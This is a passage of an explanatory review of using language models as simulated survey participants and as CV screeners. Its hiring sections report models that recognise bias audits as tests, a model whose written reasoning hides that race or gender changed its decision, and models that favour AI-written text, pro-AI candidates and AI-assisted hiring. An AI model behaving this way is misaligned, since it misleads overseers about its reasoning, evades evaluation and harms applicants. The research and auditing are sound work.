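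The kind of question also matters. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that closely repeated the interview, but the interviews still contained the answers to about one question in ten and grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten. The studies by Peng and colleagues often covered subjects that weren't in the original questionnaire.

Independent evidence also suggests that the questions are a major cause. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 Germans from a long-running household survey and tested them on 183 other questions from it. They measured accuracy by distance, as Peng and colleagues did, and also the correlation across people on each question. The best accuracy was 0.788, from Gemma 4, and the best correlation was 0.590, from Qwen 3. That correlation is three times the mega-study's, even though neither model is among the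 most capable of 2026. The task was easier because many answers in a survey about work, family and household equipment follow from others. Both figures are also the best from 60 combinations of model and method, so they would probably be slightly lower on a new set of questions.

The twins that Park and colleagues tested also showed less of some distortions when they were given both the interviews and the survey answers. They matched their own person 73% of the time and the model's generic answers 64% of the time, whereas Peng and colleagues had found that twins matched the generic answers more often. The standard deviation for Park and colleagues' twins rose from 70% of the human value with demographic facts alone to 87% with the interviews and survey answers.

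The simulated experimental effects were still far too large. Across five experiments, the typical simulated effect was 8.2 times the human one when the twins were given demographic facts and 4.9 times when they were given the combined information. In one experiment, people showed no significant effect (0.04 standard deviations), but the twins given demographic facts showed a significant effect of 0.23, and those given only survey answers showed a significant effect in the opposite direction.

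Richer information did not correct the models' hyper-rationality either. In five games with real money, the average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was between 0.27 and 0.29 whatever the prompt contained. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have given an error of 0.28, and people who repeated the games two weeks later differed from their earlier choices by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal what people value without capturing how they act when money is at stake. When they gave Qwen3.5 27B extra training on other participants' choices, its simulated players erred in the opposite direction, contributing too much to the group.

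Several of the researchers, including Park, have a financial interest in Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour, though they collected the data before it was founded. The interview transcripts are not public, so other teams can't fully check how much the interviews overlap with the test questions.

### Exaggerated and flattened groups

Many users of simulated surveys want to know how groups differ rather than how one person would answer. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues), published by the Pew Research Center in September 2026, tested whether digital twins could duplicate the results of high-quality opinion polls. The twins did so poorly and were especially prone to error for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that the simulated respondents also tended to exaggerate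 differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal.

Both errors can occur while the overall result stays correct. In an invented example, 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy, and the two groups are the same size. A simulation in which 95% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans support it still gives 50% support overall. The variation across the whole sample is also unchanged, so a check for under-dispersion at that level would not detect the errors. Yet the gap between the parties has grown from 20 points to 90, and the share of dissenters within each party has fallen from 40% to 5%.

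Park and colleagues measured this kind of sorting with Claude Opus 5.5. Among real participants, the average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26. In the simulation, it was 0.57 when the model was given only demographic facts. Adding the interviews and survey answers reduced it to 0.38, so the simulated population was still more polarised than the real one.

The evidence on which groups models predict least accurately is less consistent. Bickley reports that GPT-4's predictions of experimental effects were somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples, whereas Pew found larger errors for Republicans. Both results can be true because a model can misjudge how many Republicans support a policy and still predict how much a message will change their minds.

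Errors about race also depend on the measure. In the study by Park and colleagues, accuracy for individuals differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between racial groups. But Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* found that simulated opinion among Black and Hispanic respondents was off by about 15 points on average, and by up to 30 points in small subgroups. Verasight has an interest in this result because it sells surveys of real people. Still, the two findings don't contradict each other. Suppose two groups are each evenly split on a yes-or-no question, and a model gets 30% of the answers wrong in each. If the mistakes cancel out in one group and all point the same way in the other, individual accuracy is equal, but the second group's average is 30 points off.

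In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) studied flattening and misportrayal with 3,200 participants across 16 demographic identities. A model flattens a group when the simulated members differ less from one another than the real members do. It misportrays a group when it answers as outsiders imagine the members would, rather than as the members themselves would.

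Wang and colleagues trace misportrayal to the training text, which seldom identifies its author. A blind person who writes about cooking may never mention being blind, while a sighted person who imagines blindness has to mention it. A model told to answer as a blind person may therefore draw more on sighted people's imagined accounts than on what blind people wrote.

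## When simulated answers support a conclusion about people

A simulated result can be highly repeatable and still be wrong about people. In *Consistently Wrong* (2026), on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, Steffen Jahn and colleagues describe running the same survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with human participants and with simulated ones from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. Their most stable method was to create a varied set of personas and then expand it into a larger sample. It scored 0.86 for consistency between waves, compared with 0.87 for the human samples. But average agreement with the human answers was below 0.50 for nearly all the simulated samples.

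Researchers more often defend a simulation by showing that the model reproduces some known human results. Hullman and colleagues call this "validate-then-simulate". For example, one team found that models reproduced the main effects in experiments on trust, and proposed using the models to study human trust more broadly. Hullman and colleagues object that a model that matches people on one set of questions may not match them on another.

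Recent results with digital twins support this objection. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested twins on 16 bias experiments that the real participants had also taken. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of the human results, including the sunk-cost effect, which the other models reversed, but it did not reproduce the framing effect. A researcher who had checked V4-Flash only on sunk costs would have missed that failure.

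### Two conditions for replacing people entirely

Hullman and colleagues base their argument on *Large Language Models* (2024), in which Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan studied what happens when researchers replace a costly human measurement with a model's output. Their main examples involve labelling text, such as sorting bills in the US Congress by subject, but they apply the same reasoning to simulated participants. To analyse simulated answers as if people had given them, a researcher needs a model with no training leakage and with errors unrelated to the study's variables.

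To avoid leakage, a researcher can choose a model with published training data, or test the model on studies that appeared after its training ended. Ludwig and colleagues found that telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date does not work reliably. The models that imitate people best tend to be large commercial ones, whose developers rarely publish their training data. Tests on new material are also rare. Jacy Anthis and colleagues reviewed 53 studies that compared models with human participants and found only one that tested the model's predictions on new scenarios.

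One way around the leakage problem is to list every scenario of interest, such as all the combinations of stakes and numbers of players in a game, and collect human answers for a random selection. The model's accuracy on that selection is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole list, even if the model has memorised some of the scenarios. The estimate doesn't apply to scenarios outside the list.

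The condition on errors is harder to meet. Suppose a researcher compares donations from two equally large groups, A and B, and real people in both groups give $5.00 on average. The model's answers are $0.50 too high for group A and $0.50 too low for group B. These errors average zero, so the simulated average for everyone is correct. But the simulated groups give $5.50 and $4.50, a $1.00 difference that doesn't exist among real people.

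The general formula for a comparison of two groups is:

simulated difference = true difference + Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z)

Here Z is 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of group B, and ε is the model's error for each person. With half the people in each group, Var(Z) is 0.25. The covariance of Z and ε is the average of Z × ε minus the average of Z times the average of ε, or 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.25. The false difference is therefore 0.25 / 0.25 = 1.

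If the model's answers had been $0.50 too high for both groups, the covariance would have been zero and the simulated difference would have been correct. A small error that differs between the groups can therefore distort the comparison more than a much larger error that is the same for everyone.

The same formula applies to an experiment, with Z marking which version of a question a participant saw. A model can exaggerate everyone's caution and still give the right framing effect, as long as it exaggerates equally under both wordings. Gui and Toubia's grocery simulation did not meet this condition, because changing the price also changed what the model assumed about the customer.

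Even highly accurate labels can produce misleading estimates. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) ran a computer simulation in which 90% of the labels were correct. In a regression using those labels, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. Hullman and colleagues put the bias in the estimate at roughly 30%.

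With yes-or-no answers, even random mistakes can distort a comparison. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another would say yes, and the model gets a random 10% of answers wrong in each group. More of the mistakes fall on each group's majority answer, so the simulated shares are 58% and 42%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16. Mistakes that all fall in one group and in one direction can distort the comparison more. If the groups are equally large, such mistakes could change the gap by 20 points while overall accuracy remained 90%.

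Ludwig and colleagues also tested how much the choice of model and prompt matters. They asked five models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 mini, to label financial headlines as good or bad news for a company, using nine prompts for each model. They then estimated how the labels related to the company's later share returns. The size and direction of the relationship varied between combinations of model and prompt. Without human labels, a researcher cannot tell which combination to trust.

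A researcher who wants to replace people entirely has to show that the model's errors are unrelated to the variables in the new study. That requires human answers to the study's questions, and a researcher who has enough of those answers doesn't need the simulation.

### Correcting the simulation with human answers

Statistical calibration avoids the circular reasoning by combining a small human sample with a large simulated one. In the donation example, a sample of real donors would show that the model's answers were too high for group A and too low for group B. The researcher could then subtract each group's average error from that group's simulated answers.

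Ludwig and colleagues tested this kind of correction on the bills by repeatedly drawing samples of 5,000 and using human labels for only 250 in each. The correction removed nearly all of the bias, and the confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. The corrected estimates were also more precise than those based on the 250 human labels alone. However, a person's choice in an experiment is much harder to predict than the subject of a bill, on which trained readers can largely agree.

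A widely used method of calibration is prediction-powered inference. It starts from the human average and adjusts it with the model's predictions:

corrected mean = human mean − w × (model mean for those people − model mean for the large simulated sample)

The weight w sets how much influence the predictions have. Suppose the people in a study give an average answer of 4.0. The model predicts an average of 5.0 for those same people and 5.2 for a large simulated sample. With w = 0.5, the corrected mean is:

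4.0 − 0.5 × (5.0 − 5.2) = 4.1

The model's predictions are a whole point too high, but this doesn't distort the estimate because the bracket only compares the model's predictions with each other. The model predicts slightly lower answers for the people in the study than for the wider population. This suggests that the study happened to recruit people who give low answers, so the method raises the estimate slightly.

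Calibration works only if the simulated participants have profiles drawn from the same population as the people in the study, and the model was not trained on those people's answers. If both conditions hold and the samples are large enough, the estimate centres on the true human average, however biased the model is. But calibration needs some human answers, so it can't help with populations that researchers cannot survey, such as voters of the past. These are among the cases where simulation would be most useful.

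Calibration can correct digital twins' average scores without making the twins much better at matching individuals. When Zhang and Ma used human answers to correct their twins' personality scores, the differences between the twins' averages and people's largely disappeared, but the correlations between twins and people on individual questions hardly changed.

### How many people a simulation is worth

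For an average, the best weight is:

w = N / (N + n) × Cov(Y, f) / Var(f)

Here n is the number of people, N is the number of additional simulated answers, Y is a person's answer and f is the model's prediction for that person. If the predictions are unrelated to people's answers, w is zero and the method uses only the people's answers.

The gain in precision follows from a variance formula in Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*. It can be written as an effective sample size, the number of people who would give the same precision without any simulated answers:

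effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ²N / (N + n))

The correlation between the model's predictions and people's answers is ρ. The table shows the effective size of a sample of 1,000 people.

| Correlation (ρ) | With 1,000 simulated answers | With 100,000 simulated answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,020 | 1,041 |
| 0.3 | 1,047 | 1,098 |
| 0.5 | 1,143 | 1,329 |
| 0.7 | 1,325 | 1,942 |
| 0.9 | 1,681 | 5,050 |

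A correlation of 0.2, about what Peng and colleagues found for digital twins, adds only 4%, and more simulated answers can barely raise that figure. The correlation of 0.59 that Kinzinger and Hartmann reached on a household survey would add about 50%. Whether calibration is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on the questions.

The relevant correlation is between simulated and real answers across people who saw the same version of a question. A model could perfectly predict the average response to each wording of the disease problem without making the estimate more precise, if it couldn't tell which people would choose the gamble. Prediction-powered inference never relies on the model's averages, so the estimate is protected when they are wrong but can't benefit when they are right. GPT-4's success at forecasting which experiments have large effects therefore doesn't indicate how much calibration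 would improve an estimate.

Giving the model's predictions too much weight can make an estimate less precise than leaving them out. Suppose the predictions vary as much as people's answers do and have a correlation of 0.2 with them. With a very large simulated sample, the best weight is 0.2. A weight of 1 would increase the variance of the estimate by 60% compared with using people's answers alone, so 1,000 people would give only as much precision as 625 would without the model. If the other assumptions hold, a weight of 1 helps only when the correlation is above 0.5.

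The gains in practice have been small. Hullman and colleagues describe work by David Broska and colleagues, who combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. This raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13%. If the formula for an average applies, that implies a correlation of about 0.35 between the human and simulated decisions. Another team added simulated answers to samples of 100 people from two large social surveys and gained up to 14%.

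Better models could improve on this, but people's inconsistency sets a limit. Suppose people's answers to a question correlate at 0.5 with their answers two weeks later. A model that perfectly predicted the stable part of each person's answer would still have a ρ² of only 0.5, which would at most double the effective sample size.

The cost of the simulation matters too. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) say in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* that a human survey response typically costs several dollars. At a correlation of 0.2, the 100,000 simulated answers in the table would replace 41 people, who would cost $123 at $3 each. To save money, each simulated answer would have to cost less than about an eighth of a cent. An answer from a digital twin whose prompt contains 500 earlier answers would probably cost more.

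Some survey questions need more human answers than others. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) uses earlier surveys that have both human and simulated answers to predict how much uncertainty will remain on each new question after calibration. A company can then collect more human answers to the questions where the model is likely to help least, without running a pilot first.

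Effective sample size is easy to confuse with other measures that equate a model with a number of people. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) defines an "equivalent sample size" as the amount of human data a conventional statistical model needs to predict as well as the language model. In a similar comparison, Peng and colleagues' twins were equivalent to about 180 people. But with a correlation of about 0.2, adding them to a study of 1,000 people would increase its effective sample size by about 40.

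### A recent test with a framing problem

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the newest test of calibration in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*. They used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to simulate three foreign-policy experiments. One was a version of the disease problem. The other two tested whether people read hostile intent into a military incident when it causes deaths, and whether they discount a proposal because an adversary made it. The researchers based the persona prompts on the original participants' survey answers.

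Calibrating the simulation with a quarter of the human answers halved its typical error in the size of the effects, from 0.224 to 0.112, but almost all of the improvement came from the human answers. In a separate comparison with the same share of human answers, the average error was 0.086 with those answers alone, 0.085 when simulated answers were added with a tuned weight, and 0.100 when they were given full weight. The tuned weights were typically only 0.11 or 0.12, so the simulated answers had little influence on the combined estimates.

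Zhu and colleagues also tested whether simulated answers could correct a human sample that over-represented certain kinds of people. Across 120,000 artificial samples, the adjustment went in the right direction 53.9% of the time but reduced the error only 40.7% of the time, because it often went too far. On average, the skewed human samples were more accurate without the adjustment. The researchers gave the adjustment full weight, so a smaller weight might have done better.

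Hullman and colleagues also point out that calibration needs enough people to measure the model's errors reliably, and a study with that many people may already be precise enough without the simulated answers. They see a stronger case for calibration in subjects such as public health, where a small gain in precision may justify the extra work.

### Simulating first and testing on people afterwards

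A researcher can avoid most of these statistical problems by using simulations only to decide what to study. In this approach, which Hullman and colleagues call "simulate-then-validate", the researcher simulates many possible experiments, runs the most promising ones with people, and bases the conclusion on the human results. A bad simulation can waste money or cause the researcher to miss a good idea, but it can't by itself produce a false finding about people.

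How much the simulation helps depends on the size of the effects. Suppose a charity has 100 possible messages, of which 10 would raise donations by 0.1 standard deviations and 90 would do nothing. The errors in the simulated effects average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and they come from the model, so extra runs don't reduce them. If the charity keeps every message with a simulated effect above 0.1, it will keep about 5 effective messages and 14 useless ones.

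This is better than choosing 19 messages at random, which would yield about 2 effective ones, but it loses half of the effective messages, and most of the messages it keeps don't work. If the real effects were 0.3, the charity could raise the threshold to 0.2 and keep about 8 effective messages and 2 ineffective ones. Many effects in social science are small, so the harder case is common. Hullman and colleagues cite a set of simulated social interactions in which the model correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and both failures were among the smaller effects.

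A small human pilot can be less accurate than a simulation. With 100 people in each group, the difference between groups has a standard error of about 0.14 standard deviations, which is larger than the error in the invented simulation. But sampling error shrinks predictably as more people take part, while the size of a model's error is unknown until someone compares its answers with human results. The high rate of false positives that Cui and colleagues found suggests that a model's error can be large.

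The results from Zhu and colleagues are moderately encouraging for using simulations to screen new ideas. With personas, GPT-4o matched the human results on all three experiments when participants decided alone, including one in which people showed no significant effect. In simulated group discussions, its effects went in the same direction as the human ones in five of six comparisons. Without personas, however, who had made the proposal had a significant effect on its answers but not on people's. Three experiments on well-known biases are too few to establish how well a simulation would screen new ideas.

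The simulation also failed to identify who would respond most strongly. Zhu and colleagues compared how the effects varied with personal characteristics in 108 cases. The human and simulated results agreed in 91, all cases where neither showed a significant relationship. The simulation reproduced none of the six significant relationships in the human data and produced eleven that the human data didn't show. A charity could reasonably use such a simulation to shortlist messages, but not to decide which donors should get which message.

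### For and against the method

Anthis and colleagues made the case for simulated participants in a 2025 paper. Anthis starts from the problem that research on people is slow, expensive and hard to repeat (Stanford University, 2025). Researchers can use models that play participants or expert social scientists to cheaply test assumptions, run pilot studies and estimate how large a sample a study needs.

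The case for using simulated answers is strong where mistakes are easy to correct. Researchers can use a simulated pilot to find a confusing instruction or a broken questionnaire before they pay participants, even if the model's answers don't match people's. In *Validating language models as study participants* (2025), Jessica Hullman suggests also having a model generate plausible data that contradict the researcher's expectations, to check whether the planned analysis would handle them.

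Estimating sample sizes is riskier because it relies on the size of the simulated effect. In the large test by Ashokkumar and colleagues, GPT-4 predicted effects around twice their real size. The number of people a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a study planned around a doubled effect would have only a quarter of the people it needs. Its chance of detecting the real effect would be about 29% instead of the intended 80%.

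*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* argues against replacing human participants with language models. It objects that predicting text is not the same as human intelligence, and that researchers should not attribute human qualities to a system because it writes like a person. It also argues that a model is not an average human, and that a persona prompt can wrongly treat everyone with the same identity as alike. Finally, it argues that a match between a model's output and human behaviour doesn't explain the behaviour, and that the output is not evidence from people.

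Some of these objections don't count against using models for forecasting, because a language model could in principle predict people's choices without thinking as they do. The objection about explanation is more serious for psychology, because a model can match people's average choices while learning differently from them, as Horowitz and Plonsky's models did.

The two positions are closer than they seem. *Six Fallacies* accepts models as tools for role-play and for testing hypotheses quickly, if researchers check the output against human data. Van Loon and Kanopka, in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, similarly treat the models' predictions as extra measurements in a randomised experiment with people.

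Researchers still disagree about how much would change with better models. *Six Fallacies* separates technical limits, which engineering could remove, from conceptual ones that follow from the differences between statistical and biological intelligence. More accurate predictions would raise ρ, and so reduce the number of people a calibrated study needs. They would also make screening more efficient. But a long record of accurate predictions would not establish that the model's errors are unrelated to the variables in a new study, so a researcher making a firm claim about people would still need to check it against some human answers.

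## Language models in hiring decisions

A language model used to screen job applicants should be judged by whether it treats equally qualified people alike, because it is no longer being used to simulate a person. Matching human recruiters would be a poor goal, since experiments have repeatedly found that recruiters favour some names over others.

### Where a model can affect the outcome

A model can rank all the CVs for a job, score them one at a time, compare candidates, summarise a CV for a recruiter or assess an interview. A bias in ranking or scoring can remove applicants before any person sees them, and even a small bias matters when few applicants get through. For example, if scores follow a bell curve and a model marks one group down by a tenth of a standard deviation, a pass mark that lets through 50% of the other group lets through 46% of this one. A pass mark that lets through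 only 5% of the other group lets through about 4% of this one, so its members are about a fifth less likely to pass.

A biased summary changes what the recruiter knows about an applicant. In an example from *Bias in the Tails* (2026), GPT-4o mini described a candidate's background as suited to an "innovative" workplace under an Asian woman's name and a "communicative" one under a Black man's. An automatic measure of assertive wording scored the two summaries 0.97 and 0.06. The paper's examples were chosen for their large differences, so they don't show how often this happens.

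There is less evidence on interviews. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) cites a 2025 study that changed the names in Indian interview transcripts to suggest a different gender, caste or region, and found no significant effect.

### Matched CVs and the selection-rate ratio

Most audits use matched CVs, which are copies of one CV that differ only in a name or another sign of identity. The researcher gives the copies to a recruiter or a model. Because the qualifications are identical, a consistent difference in the outcome must come from the name or other sign of identity.

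Economists developed the method by sending fictitious applications to real employers. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that applications with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) report in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points in a 2022 experiment with more than 83,000 applications.

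Auditors often express such a difference as a selection-rate ratio, the share of one group selected divided by the share selected in the most successful group. If 24% of Black applicants and 30% of white applicants get an interview, the ratio is 24/30, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb American regulators adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination.

The same gap between two groups' success rates gives a lower ratio when the employer is more selective. A gap of 6 points gives a ratio of 0.8 when the more successful group's rate is 30%, but 0.93 when it is 90%. In the 2004 experiment, the gap was only about 3.2 points, but employers called back 6.5% of applicants with Black names, so the ratio was about 0.67.

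The design of an audit can also produce a low selection-rate ratio. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) had nine open-weight models compare CVs with the same qualifications but different signs of ethnic background. When the models had to pick a winner, the selection-rate ratio against the Anglo comparison was 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. When they could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time, and the apparent discrimination disappeared. When forced to choose, the models had mostly picked whichever CV came first.

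Models may also recognise that they are being tested for bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) showed five models four copies of one application under different names. When later asked what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The researchers therefore disguised their main ranking test by putting the names on applications of varying quality, and the models volunteered this explanation only 2% of the time.

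### Bias by group

*Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) describes a 2024 audit that simulated CV screening with three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers. The software ranks CVs by how similar their numbers are to those of the job description. According to the University of Washington, the models preferred CVs with white-sounding names in 85% of tests and those with women's names in 11%. They never preferred a Black man's name to a white man's.

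Those percentages show how often a group came out ahead, not by how much. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) give a better idea of the size in a later experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI*, in which they ranked CVs with three embedding models of this kind and looked at the top 10%. When they compared white and Black men, about 83% of the CVs in the top group belonged to white men. If the two groups started out equally large, the selection-rate ratio of Black to white men was about 0.2.

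Models that answer questions have given very different results. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) had 14 such models read candidate profiles for real American job postings and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone screening. Each model evaluated 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the candidate had a Black or white name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs. It accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points, the same as in the 2022 experiment with real employers.

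Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points (Llama 3.1 8B), and the other four showed no clear difference between Black and white names. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points (Claude 3 Haiku). GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations and suspect that post-training caused it. But their claim about the older generation rests on GPT-3.5, the only 2023 model in the panel. A single reversal also doesn't fit a 2025 study, cited by Keita and colleagues, in which a GPT model gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones.

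The direction of the bias can also depend on the task. Keita and colleagues had five older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in twelve versions that combined two genders with six racial or ethnic groups. Each model did this in two roles, as a regular recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. An employer that checked only its shortlists for bias would miss this.

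Names explain only part of that gap, because the male and female versions also described the candidate in different words, such as "decisive" or "empathetic". When the researchers made the descriptions identical for 300 CVs, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a regular recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

The most recent models show little average bias in simple tests. Vohra and Ravikiran tested Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 397B and Kimi K3 on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. The models shortlisted about 56% of job applicants, and the rates for Black and white names differed by at most about half a percentage point. However, the study used only 12 basic CVs and signalled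 race and gender only through names.

An average gap near zero can hide unequal treatment of individual applicants, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. Roy and colleagues tested four open-weight models on Indian CVs with surnames from protected and other castes, and found no significant overall difference. Yet GPT OSS 120B scored one version of an IT worker's CV at 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers picked out such cases afterwards, and the differences went both ways, so they are not evidence of caste bias. But an individual applicant can still get a lower score because of a surname.

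### What realistic details bring back

The simple prompts in many audits may miss biases that appear in practice. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models the CVs of IT workers with names that signalled race and gender. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. When the task description was basic, the models showed almost no bias.

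The researchers then added Meta's name, a location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted Black candidates at a rate 6 to 9 percentage points higher than white candidates with the same CV. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. The models also favoured women over men, though generally by a smaller margin. Removing phrases about diversity from the description made little difference.

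The racial gap in the Meta test disappeared when the commercial models wrote out their reasoning, but it came back when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. For 63 CVs, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the signalled race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never included either as a reason.

This weakens the reassuring results from 2026, because Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts with reasoning mostly turned off. The five models they tested may be fairer than those of 2025, or a simple test may again have missed the bias. An employer could settle this for its own hiring only by testing with its own prompt, job description and selection rate. Karvonen and Marks's test was also incomplete, because most of their prompts had no detailed job description.

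### Order and presentation

The order in which CVs appear can also hurt a candidate's chances. Roy and colleagues made stronger and weaker versions of 14 CVs by adding or removing relevant qualifications, then had models compare them. All four models chose the stronger CV more often when it came second, by 58% for Nemotron 3 Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These two models chose it less than half of the time when it came first. The models could also declare a tie, so this doesn't strictly support Roy and colleagues' conclusion that the weaker candidate was then more likely to win. In lists of four, the strongest candidate did best when listed last.

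Other models favour the top of the list. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings of four candidates, being listed first raised a candidate by about a tenth of a place on average. This effect is small, but it was about twice the largest difference they measured between racial groups in those rankings, though chance could explain why it was larger. Since the direction varies between models, an employer can't correct for order with a fixed adjustment. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more general remedy, in which the model ranks the same candidates several times in random orders. With only two candidates, the employer can run both orders and treat the candidates as tied if the winner changes.

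The other candidates on a list can also affect a hiring decision, through the attraction effect. Suppose Ann has more experience and Ben has better qualifications. Adding Carl, who has the same qualifications as Ann but slightly less experience, should not affect the choice between Ann and Ben, but it can make recruiters more likely to choose Ann. Human recruiters show this effect, and *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) found it in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when the models acted as recruiters. The digital twins in Peng and colleagues' study did not show the effect when choosing products, so it evidently depends on the model or the task.

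How a CV describes the same work also affects the salary a model estimates. In the salary study by Keita and colleagues, stereotypically male descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role. This is not purely a framing effect, because the descriptions included phrases such as "technical lead" and "people manager", which can suggest different jobs. Kraishan found anchoring in models' management decisions, so a candidate's previous salary could also pull a model's estimate towards it.

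Finally, the form of the answer can hide relevant differences between CVs. Roy and colleagues found that scores out of 100 reflected changes in qualifications better than a choice between "shortlist" and "reject". MiniMax M3 gave a software engineer's CV an average of 72.0. The score fell to 59.5 without three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 with three extra ones, but the model shortlisted all three versions every time. But scores from different models aren't interchangeable. The cut-off that best matched a model's own shortlisting decisions was 53 for MiniMax M3 and 73 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so MiniMax M3 would normally shortlist a CV it scored at 60, while DeepSeek V4 Pro would normally reject one with that score.

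### Preference for model-written CVs

Some biases have no obvious human counterpart. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025), models wrote new opening summaries for 2,245 CVs that people had written before such tools were common. Each model then chose between its own summary and the original for the same person. The researchers measured self-preference as the difference between the two probabilities:

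self-preference = P(chooses its own summary) − P(chooses the human one)

The five larger models' preference for their own summaries measured between 67% and 82% after adjusting for writing quality. GPT-4o's 82% means that it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time. Better writing can't fully explain this preference, because the three models compared with human judges tended to choose their own summaries even when the judges preferred the originals.

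Much of this bias seems to be towards model-written text in general, so "self-preference" may not be the best name for it. When Xu and colleagues had models compare their own summaries with those of other models, the preference for their own was much weaker, and GPT-4o tended to prefer DeepSeek V3's summaries to its own.

Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists for 24 occupations to estimate the effect on applicants. Each pool contained five people's CVs in two versions, one with the human summary and one with the model's, and the model chose four of the ten. The versions with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The effect would probably be smaller in a real pool, where applicants also differ in their qualifications. The simulation doesn't show that applicants need to use the same model as the employer, because it included no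 summaries by other models.

The table shows self-preference before and after two remedies. One was an instruction to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. The other was a majority vote among the model and two small models with little or no self-preference.

| Model | No remedy | Instruction | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
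| DeepSeek V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The vote is probably less effective than it looks, because lower self-preference is not evidence that the panel makes better choices. If two coin tosses replaced the small models, they would outvote the large model a quarter of the time. That would cut GPT-4o's self-preference from 82% to 41%, but it would also halve its ability to recognise a better CV.

*LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) also found that models screening CVs could favour candidates who expressed trust in AI over others who were equally qualified. In *BiasLab* (2026), models uniformly preferred AI-assisted hiring, which makes them an unreliable source of advice on whether to use AI in hiring.

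### Whether human reviewers correct the model

Many employers have a person make the final choice, but this helps only if that person notices and resists biased recommendations. Wilson and colleagues tested whether people do so, using 528 participants in the United States. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates. Two were white men, two were equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and one was clearly unqualified. The researchers controlled the supposed AI recommendations. The table shows how likely participants were to choose more white than non-white candidates.

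| Candidates the AI recommended | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% | 41% |
| One white, one non-white | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly white | 75% | 70% |
| Only white | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly non-white | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-white | 9% | 14% |

When the recommendations were moderately biased, people reproduced the bias almost exactly. They resisted extreme bias only slightly. Even those who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant often followed them.

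The 90% is the share of decisions in which most of the chosen candidates were white, not the share of chosen candidates who were white. Participants had to choose three of the four qualified candidates, so a white majority meant two white candidates and one other. On average, they chose about 95% of the white candidates and 55% of the others, a selection-rate ratio of about 0.58. With no recommendations, the ratio was about 1.

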